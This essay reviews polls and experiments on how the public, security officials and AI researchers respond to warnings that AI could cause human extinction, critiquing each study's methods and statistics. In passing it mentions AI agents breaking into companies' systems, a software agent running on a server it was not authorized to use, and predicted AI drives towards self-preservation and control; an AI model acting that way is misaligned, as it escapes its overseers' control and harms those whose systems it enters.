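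These 89 people were already worried at the start. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was in the 40–60 percent bracket. They were instructed to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Ninety-three percent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, so there was little room for agreement to increase.

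After the event the median was in the 60–80 percent bracket. Going from "50 percent" to "70 percent" sounds dramatic, but the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same bracket both times. The changes depended on how much people said they already knew:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
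| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people, too few to conclude that the warning persuades beginners while experts see its flaws. Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend among experts weak. They give it a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, which any two people who moved in the same direction would produce.

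The pattern among the other groups is stronger, but people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk might well decide that they had known very little before, which would make beginners look easier to persuade than they are.

Across the whole audience, 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers raised them. The reported likelihood ratio, 3,734 to 1, is based on this split and is strong evidence against the changes being random. It can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of people who agree with him. Forty people also answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the results are too favourable.

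Even so, none of the 15 people who knew only a little lowered their estimate after an hour on human extinction. If blunt warnings routinely put newcomers off, a few of them should have lowered it, even in a sympathetic audience.

### Arguments with and without rebuttals

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. Outside a poll, most people who hear a warning also hear someone dismiss it.

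In its first poll, AI Impacts showed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1 percent of the time. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

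That is a much smaller response than Wilson's 79 percent. One study asked about concern and the other about probability, and someone can become more concerned without changing their estimate of the probability. But both used short texts, and much of the gap probably comes from the way Wilson asked. Even the rise of 1.3 points is uncertain. About 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6 percent of the time.

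One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates and third from the top for being "compelling". A reader of the LessWrong version of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that the argument is compelling as a claim about music. A high score for "compelling" may therefore not measure whether a text makes people fear extinction.

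People also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they used a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem reasonable. With a slider, they changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice. A study that used buttons before the message and a slider afterwards could therefore find a large rise in estimates even if the message had no effect.

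The argument that experts give extinction substantial credence, such as 5 percent, was the least effective at raising estimates. The median respondent had started at 11 percent, so the experts' figure was reassuring to many people. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the full ranking is too noisy to trust, but a campaigner who quotes a number should first find out whether the audience's own number is higher.

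Appeals to authority also had limited success in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In these focus groups, liberals and conservatives registered their reactions while listening to a script. The July version said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were warning of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August the full story of the Hugging Face hack was public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering.

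This is a useful lead, but Engagious changed other things in the script at the same time. It added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. To isolate the hack's effect, someone would need to randomly assign listeners to two scripts that differed only in whether they included it.

### Letting chance decide who hears what

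In a *randomised message test*, researchers decide at random which message, if any, each person gets. The groups will then be alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things nobody measured. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

The largest test of extinction warnings among these studies is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten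 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics of the warnings say. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from the control group's.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
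|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
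| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would come out significant at the usual 5 percent level. The last two rows show why experiments are worth repeating. In May, the existential headlines seemed to make immediate harms look less serious, the distraction critics had predicted, but this effect was gone in June, when the sample was larger.

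The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as they would if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. That's a modest effect, but readers saw only five headlines, and the result held up in a second sample on the same scale. It was less clear on a ten-point scale, so the answer format matters here too.

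The rise counts against the strongest version of the terror management argument, in which people reject the warning at once. They might still dismiss it later, and testing that would mean asking them again after a week or two. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't measure how long the effects it found lasted either.

The question about capability was also ambiguous. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a reader could give a higher rating without expecting anyone to die. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. The control group read nothing, so some of the effect could come from spending a minute thinking about AI. Headlines about an unrelated subject would have been a better control.

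Like Wilson and the Existential Risk Observatory, they recruited through Prolific, though they balanced their samples by ideology and gender. A commenter on the Observatory's study warned that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated. Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other but not representative of the country.

### Measuring the outcome that matters

Even a well-designed test shows a message's effect only on the outcomes it measures. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and finds that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. Its example says that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, healthcare and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires.

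This result may not show that talking about jobs works, because the outcome was support for a party, and some viewers may have liked other things the video offered, such as free healthcare. The report also doesn't show an extinction warning for comparison. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that favours technological innovation, calls the jobs claim false and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". An experiment can measure the effect of a false message as accurately as that of a true one, so honest campaigners have to check separately that the script is true.

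### What came last in the October 2025 test

The evidence that campaigners cite most directly against extinction warnings comes from a study by Trippenbach and colleagues, which used a different method. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

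They used *MaxDiff*, short for maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. That makes 60 appearances shared among 18 messages, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

A message that everyone always picks as best scores +1, and one that everyone always picks as worst scores −1.

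Trippenbach and colleagues had good reasons to use MaxDiff. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to give nearly everything high marks, and some are more generous than others. MaxDiff makes them choose between messages, which is much easier than ranking all 18, and it indicates how far apart the messages are as well as which comes first. The researchers argue that it also resembles real life, where issues compete for attention. They kept the messages similar in length so that no theme would win because its messages were shorter.

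Of the six themes, jobs performed best, children did nearly as well and more consistently, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Three messages are a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, the middle of the scale. Three other extinction warnings might also have scored better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages.

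### Why last place can still persuade

In every set, one message gets a plus and another gets a minus, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero however good or bad they are. The scores only rank the 18 messages against each other, and there would be a bottom three even if all of them were brilliant or all were useless.

An invented example has two towns, four messages, and a petition that 10 percent of people would sign without hearing any of the messages. Everyone ranks the messages in the same order, so the scores are the same in both towns.

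| Message | MaxDiff score | Would sign in Town A | Would sign in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +1 | 18% | 11% |
| Children | 0 | 17% | 10% |
| Weapons | 0 | 16% | 9% |
| Extinction | −1 | 15% | 5% |
| No message | not shown | 10% | 10% |

An extinction warning could raise the number of signatures by half in one town and cut it by half in another. A MaxDiff test would give the same result in both towns, because it compares messages only with each other, not with hearing no message. Adding a control group that hears no message would show a campaigner whether the warning raises or lowers the number of signatures.

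Averages can also hide a keen minority. If 20 percent of people pick a message as best and 60 percent pick it as worst each time it appears, it scores −0.4. A message that nobody picks as best and 40 percent pick as worst gets the same score. A campaign that needs a majority of voters has reason to avoid both, but one that needs a few thousand committed volunteers would much prefer the first.

The October test is still useful to a charity that can afford only one leaflet and has to choose a theme, because its ranking is evidence against choosing extinction. The ranking can't show that the warning fails to move people, let alone that it puts them off. It also doesn't measure openness, since Ruth might pick the extinction message as the least likely to make her write to her senator and still think it deserves an answer.

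### Predicted action and real action

The October test also asked people to predict their own behaviour, and people who say a message would make them sign a petition often don't sign one. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely linked the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. So the jobs theme, which won the test, could lead more people to retrain without leading more of them to write to Congress.

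Measuring real action is harder but possible. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults for about seven minutes and try to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

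Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. In the second study, filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the AI combine all the others, added 23.7 points.

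Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on opinion and effects on petition signing. The two could still be related, because the first study's correlation of 0.05 came from only 15 versions of the conversation, and by the usual formula the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. But the message that changes opinions most may not be the one that persuades the most people to sign a petition.

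The conversations mostly changed the opinions of opponents and people who were unsure, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. If extinction warnings work the same way, a study that measures only changes of opinion will miss their effect on people like Ruth, who already backs a ban but has never signed anything.

### What the experiments mean for blunt talk

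These studies give some support to Soares and Yudkowsky. In the best experiment, which used Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, warnings about humanity's survival made people take the danger a little more seriously. The weaker studies mostly suggest the same effect. Little experimental evidence supports campaigners who avoid the subject for fear of driving ordinary people away.

But none of these studies tested Soares's more specific claim, that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by having an actor record the same warning twice, once plainly and once with apologies and nervous jokes, and randomly assigning viewers to one version. The first AI Impacts poll also suggests a harder test, in which a critic replies to the warning. A blunt claim that does well on its own might do badly once someone has called it science fiction. One reader of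 the AI Impacts post suggested adding an answer to each counterargument, which would be closer to a real debate.

Trippenbach and colleagues have decent evidence that Americans *expect* to be moved more by messages about jobs and children than by messages about extinction, but no evidence that extinction warnings fail. Campaigners may not have to choose between present harms and extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that existential headlines reduce concern about present harms, and Engagious had some success with a script that went from present harms to the Hugging Face hack and then to catastrophe. Engagious never tried the reverse order, so its focus groups can't show that starting with jobs is better than starting with extinction.

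One experiment could settle much of the disagreement between the two sides. It would randomly assign people to hear a blunt extinction warning, a message about jobs, or something unrelated, then invite them all to sign the same real petition, such as one to ban the development of superintelligence. The petition has to be the same for everyone because people who fear for their jobs may be eager to sign something, but that might be a demand for retraining grants rather than a ban.

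Such an experiment would still miss one part of openness, the willingness to listen, because its participants would be paid to listen. Nearly all the people in these studies had also agreed to take part in research or, at Harvard, chosen to spend an evening hearing the argument. A researcher could measure willingness to listen by letting people skip the message without losing their payment, and comparing how many skip the extinction warning with how many skip the one about jobs.

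## Surveying officials, security professionals and AI researchers

In September 2025, a commenter on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a LessWrong post about the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, was close to commissioning a poll of US national security officials. The poll would ask them directly at what probability of human extinction they would support each of several measures. The commenter thought that estimates of doom matter much more to people on the forum than to policymakers, and suspected that if the US government really believed AI companies had a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, FBI agents would descend on the companies at once.

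This is a *threshold question*, which asks what level of risk a person would accept, or at what level they would support a given measure. If the commenter is right about the FBI, campaigners only have to convince officials that the chance of extinction is one in four, or perhaps one in fifty, rather than that extinction is likely.

One person offered to help find funding, and another pointed out that the hard part would be getting security officials to answer. Former officials are probably easier to reach, but their views may not predict those of current officials.

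### 350 invitations and 111 answers

Less than a month later, probably by coincidence, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) announced a study that would cover policymakers' appetite for risk. One funder was the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Because it campaigns for a ban, it has an interest in alarming results, so the study's wording deserves a close look. The foreword was co-written by Jack Shanahan, the retired general who wrote a sceptical blurb for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It explains that the project borrows from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead.

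*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes a survey of more than 70 questions that took 30 to 50 minutes. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. It promised confidentiality, offered $150, and let 16 people answer in an interview instead of online.

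Of the 111 national security practitioners and policymakers surveyed, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes a co-author, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, as saying that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach. Nearly a third of those invited took part, so an organisation with the right contacts can overcome the obstacle raised on the forum.

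Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through contacts, and they warn that their convenience sample probably has too many people who consider AI an important issue. Ninety-three percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Officials who rarely think about AI are mostly missing, and they may be less open to an extinction warning. Another hundred people from the same networks would probably lean the same way, so the sample size can't keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction", as the foreword says it was meant to.

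The survey also doesn't show whether former officials answer like serving ones, because the 87 percent figure combines them. The institute could publish the two groups' answers separately without naming anyone. If the answers were similar, later pollsters could rely on former officials with more confidence.

### Losing control, catastrophe and extinction

The survey asked for the probability of three increasingly bad outcomes.

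| Outcome | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10%; most gave a lower figure |
| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | A majority said below 1% |

A campaigner could quote the first row to show that the security world is alarmed, and a sceptic could quote the last to dispute that. The contrast is sharper than it looks, because respondents gave extinction the lowest probabilities even though that question covered the longest period.

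Suppose that someone gave the median answer of 33 percent for loss of control and just under 1 percent for extinction. Even if every extinction scenario began with AI escaping control within ten years, the chance of extinction after such an escape would be at most

0.01 / 0.33 = 0.03

This person therefore thinks that if AI escapes control, humanity has at least a 97 percent chance of surviving the next 50 years. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree strongly. A campaigner would do better to argue with this person about what happens after control fails than about whether it could fail. However, different people may have produced the two results, so the institute would need to cross-tabulate the answers to show how many respondents hold both views.

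Part of the contrast may come from the vagueness of "outside human control", which could describe a superintelligence that nobody can switch off or a software agent that operates for a weekend on a server it wasn't authorized to use. Many respondents work in security, where the second is easy to imagine. They answered just before the Hugging Face hack became public, as Tkeshelashvili stressed at the launch event. After a summer of such incidents, some people might say that AI has already operated outside human control without becoming any more worried about extinction.

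The answer format may also have contributed. Respondents seem to have typed a number for loss of control but picked from ranges for catastrophe and extinction. In AI Impacts' polls of ordinary Americans, people gave lower estimates when they chose from ranges than when they used a slider. The format also complicates comparison with the public, whose median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 15 percent when Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage in 2023. The security professionals look much less alarmed, and Ruth's one in twenty would put her above most of them. But they may be more used to thinking about small probabilities, and their options included "below 1 percent".

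At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33 percent, so at least half of them put the chance at one in three or lower. A fairer summary, and still a striking one, is that 87 percent put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

The people who didn't respond add more uncertainty. If all 111 respondents answered the catastrophe question, about 29 gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The share among all 350 people invited could then be anywhere from 8 to 77 percent, depending on how the other 239 would have answered. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but saying "a quarter of the national security community" assumes that the people who didn't take part think like those who did.

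### What the 61 percent counts

The survey's best-known result compares respondents' estimates of catastrophic risk with the most risk they think society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent, and 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

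Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. They report that 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit. Only 56 people had given concrete answers to both questions, and the published percentages imply these numbers:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
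|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61 percent is 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. The 55 respondents who didn't give two numbers may have had good reasons, and some respondents doubt that a numerical limit makes sense at all. Leaving the 55 out of the calculation is reasonable, but readers need to know that they were left out.

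The executive summary correctly describes the result as 61 percent of those who answered both questions. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), drops that qualification and refers to "a majority of national security experts". A heading in the survey's appendix states that most experts place the risk *above* their acceptable threshold, but only 45 percent of the 56 did.

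The nine people in the middle are hard to classify. Someone who estimates the risk at 1.5 percent and would accept 4 percent has probably picked the same range twice, and so has someone who estimates 4 percent and would accept 1.5 percent, but only the first is comfortable with the risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe the limit in two ways. Their text calls it the maximum that society should accept, but a chart caption calls it a level of risk that would make pursuing AI leadership unacceptable. A person whose estimate equals their limit accepts the risk under the first description and rejects it under the second.

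Chance also matters with a group this small. If the 56 were a random sample, which they aren't, the 95% Wilson intervals would be 48 to 72 percent for the 61 percent result and 32 to 58 percent for the 45 percent result, so neither could establish a majority.

People who aren't very worried can also think the risk is higher than society should accept. A hypothetical retired colonel might put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent and set his limit at half a percent. He counts towards the headline result as much as someone who expects a catastrophe and would accept almost any risk to avoid falling behind China. More than a third of respondents set their limit below 1 percent, so strict limits probably explain much of the result. Campaigners may find this more useful than high estimates, because they don't need to raise the colonel's estimate when he already thinks 2 percent is too much.

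But the survey doesn't show what the colonel would do about the risk. The institute asked how much risk was acceptable, whereas the forum proposal was to ask officials at what probability they would support particular measures. A person can call a risk unacceptable and still oppose every available way of reducing it, perhaps because they expect rival countries to keep developing AI anyway. When respondents chose between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Comparing these answers with respondents' limits on acceptable risk would show whether people who think the risk is too high also want to slow down.

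### Whether security professionals are open to the warning

The majority who put the chance of extinction below 1 percent may include people who are open to the warning as well as people who aren't. This lowest range covers both people who find the idea absurd and people who put the chance at one in 200 and think the government should have a plan. Someone with Shanahan's views, sceptical but in favour of precautions, could easily have picked it.

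Other answers suggest some openness. When respondents ranked the top three threats that AI poses to national security, 39 percent included humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. That tied for third place with cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems, behind misuse by adversaries (72 percent) and automated disinformation (51 percent). Only 10 percent would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind most relevant to warnings about superintelligence. This suggests little enthusiasm for what the leading companies are trying to build, but it doesn't show support for a ban, since respondents could have been choosing where to spend money first.

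The written comments are harder to use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list as a point of consensus that most respondents thought misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and the erosion of human oversight get too little attention, but their detailed findings attribute the same concern to "a smaller but insistent group". Comments were optional, so even an exact count would describe only the people who chose to write. Several commenters rejected the idea of artificial general intelligence as a guide to policy, and some suspected companies of using it to attract investment. A warning that starts with superintelligence would have to overcome that suspicion.

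The published results don't show how these people react when they hear an extinction warning. They include no question on whether extinction deserves to be taken seriously whatever its probability, and none on how likely it would have to be for respondents to support a particular measure, so they can't be used to test the commenter's prediction about the FBI. Most respondents put the risk so far below 25 percent that a pollster would have to ask them to suppose it was that high. A better threshold question would ask whether they would support the measure at each of several supposed probabilities.

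### Local officials and members of Congress

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys, both done before the institute's, of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships. The first had 524 respondents in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, and the second had 504 in the spring of 2023. The share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose more among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent, than among Democrats, from 75 to 84 percent. In 2022 officials were evenly divided on whether AI's overall impact by 2100 would be positive or negative, but a year later 55 percent expected it to be negative and 22 percent positive.

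These officials mainly expected problems such as surveillance (83 percent) and misinformation (69 percent), so their support for regulation isn't evidence that they feared extinction. It does show how fast officials' opinions can change. Hatz and colleagues link ChatGPT to the shift but can't rule out other causes. One of several possibilities is the extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety published around the time of the second wave, in May and June 2023.

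The survey also let officials say that they didn't know. About a quarter said so when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A county commissioner who has never dealt with AI can give an answer without having a real opinion as easily as a voter can, though people usually assume that elites hold considered views. Pollsters should therefore offer officials a "don't know" option too.

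County officials can't stop anyone from building superintelligence, so national legislators matter more. In the institute's survey, 17 percent of the respondents who had served in government, or about 16 people, had experience of Congress as members, staff or employees of its support agencies. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points. The study that scored the public statements of all 535 members covers Congress far better, but it doesn't capture views they kept private.

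A confidential poll of legislators would have a statistical advantage over a poll of voters, because a legislature is small. When a sample includes a large part of the population, its margin of error shrinks by a factor of

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

where N is the size of the population and n the size of the sample. If 200 randomly chosen members out of 535 answered, this factor would be 0.79, which would reduce the margin from 6.9 points to 5.5. The members who refused would still be the bigger problem, since the ones who ignore a survey about AI are probably the least interested in it. The pollster would also have to record who filled in the form. Staff may answer on a member's behalf, and a 26-year-old technology adviser could be much more open to the warning than the senator.

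### What AI researchers worry about most

AI researchers are easier to reach than senators because their papers often include an email address. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take a survey. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), draws on 4,260 usable responses from people working in more than 90 countries. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, but only 4.3 percent of those invited gave usable responses.

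Respondents answered an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, placing some replies in two or three. The most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6 percent of replies, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk appeared in 3.4 percent, or about 126 people's replies. O'Donovan and colleagues call these results a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

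The team member who did most of the sorting is more careful. In a blog post, Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The categories show how much this matters:

| Category | Share of replies |
|---|---|
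| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Together these categories make up at most 10.4 percent of replies, about the same as the top worry on the list. The true share is probably lower, because some replies could be in more than one category. The total would also include people who don't fear extinction. For example, one reply under alignment and control was about making important decisions with AI whose aims nobody has checked, which could describe AI used in a hospital. But Karanam combines categories in the same way elsewhere, adding malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use to conclude that nearly a quarter of replies were about how people use AI. Whether extinction looks like a fringe worry therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the replies.

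A bigger problem is that the question can't show how many researchers are concerned about extinction, though Karanam answers that in the subtitle with "our survey suggests not". Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, but most buy insurance and would listen to an electrician who said the wiring was dangerous. The open question measures salience well because it doesn't suggest any answers, but measuring openness requires a different question.

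O'Donovan and colleagues also collected these answers more than two years ago, in June and July 2024. That was well before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems, so the figures reflect the profession's views at that time.

### Asking researchers for a probability

In 2023, AI Impacts polled AI researchers for the third time. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the group invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Half of them put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5 percent or more.

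Headlines reported this as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but disempowerment may leave everyone alive. A researcher who expects machines to make all the important decisions forever, while humans live comfortably but without power, could have given a high figure without expecting anyone to die.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, since nobody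 asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions didn't specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk. She didn't want this question to crowd out all others, but thought at least one survey should include it. Critics had also pointed to the group's funding from effective altruists, whose movement is known for its worries about AI. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

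Dietterich is right that an assumption can inflate an estimate. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction if someone builds such a machine, and a 50 percent chance that anyone ever will. If extinction can't happen without the machine, the overall chance is

0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

A journalist who left out the assumption would report double this researcher's actual estimate. The researcher's objection applies only to questions that contain the assumption, but a pollster can solve the problem by asking for both probabilities.

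His refusal may matter more than his argument, because if researchers who find the subject overblown are more likely to ignore the survey, the remaining answers will be too high on average. AI Impacts could check this by sending a random part of the sample an invitation that doesn't mention the long-term future, and comparing the results. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who also ignored her invitation, suspected a different bias, towards junior people who get less email.

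Still, Grace has the stronger argument about whether to ask researchers at all. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters, and they are right that skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. But even an inaccurate estimate is evidence of how open a researcher is to the idea of extinction from AI, since someone who writes "5 percent" hasn't dismissed it.

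### Whether researchers know the arguments

People can't properly consider a warning if they have never come across the reasoning behind it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to rate their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied.

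One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their final goals are. It is an important step in many arguments that AI could cause extinction. Most of the experts weren't familiar with the term, though Field's figures are inconsistent. He writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in his detailed results 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which means at least 37 percent had heard of it. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the central subject of AI safety, or had only heard of it, compared with 2 percent for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

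The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with the safety terms. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining the basic concepts. This may be good advice, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about the subject. His recruitment also produced some of the pattern, because about 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship on AI risk, who naturally knew the terms and worried more. Repeating the analysis without them would show whether the pattern holds.

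People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Since 63 percent barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14 percent accepted something close to the prediction without being familiar with its name. A campaigner speaking to machine-learning researchers could probably leave out the jargon without losing anything.

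Field also asked respondents whether they agreed with several statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which comes closer to measuring openness than anything in the other surveys of researchers. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. The two answers are compatible, since respondents may think, much as Shanahan does, that the loudest warnings exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention. Some may just have agreed with whatever statement they were shown, though, and "catastrophic" doesn't have to mean extinction.

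### Why the figures can all be right

Consider a hypothetical machine-learning researcher who worries most about AI-written propaganda. If pressed for a number, she puts the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent, and she thinks her colleagues should be working to reduce that risk. She would be among the 97 percent who didn't name existential risk in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, the half who gave AI Impacts a figure of 5 percent or more, and the 77 percent who agreed with Field's statement.

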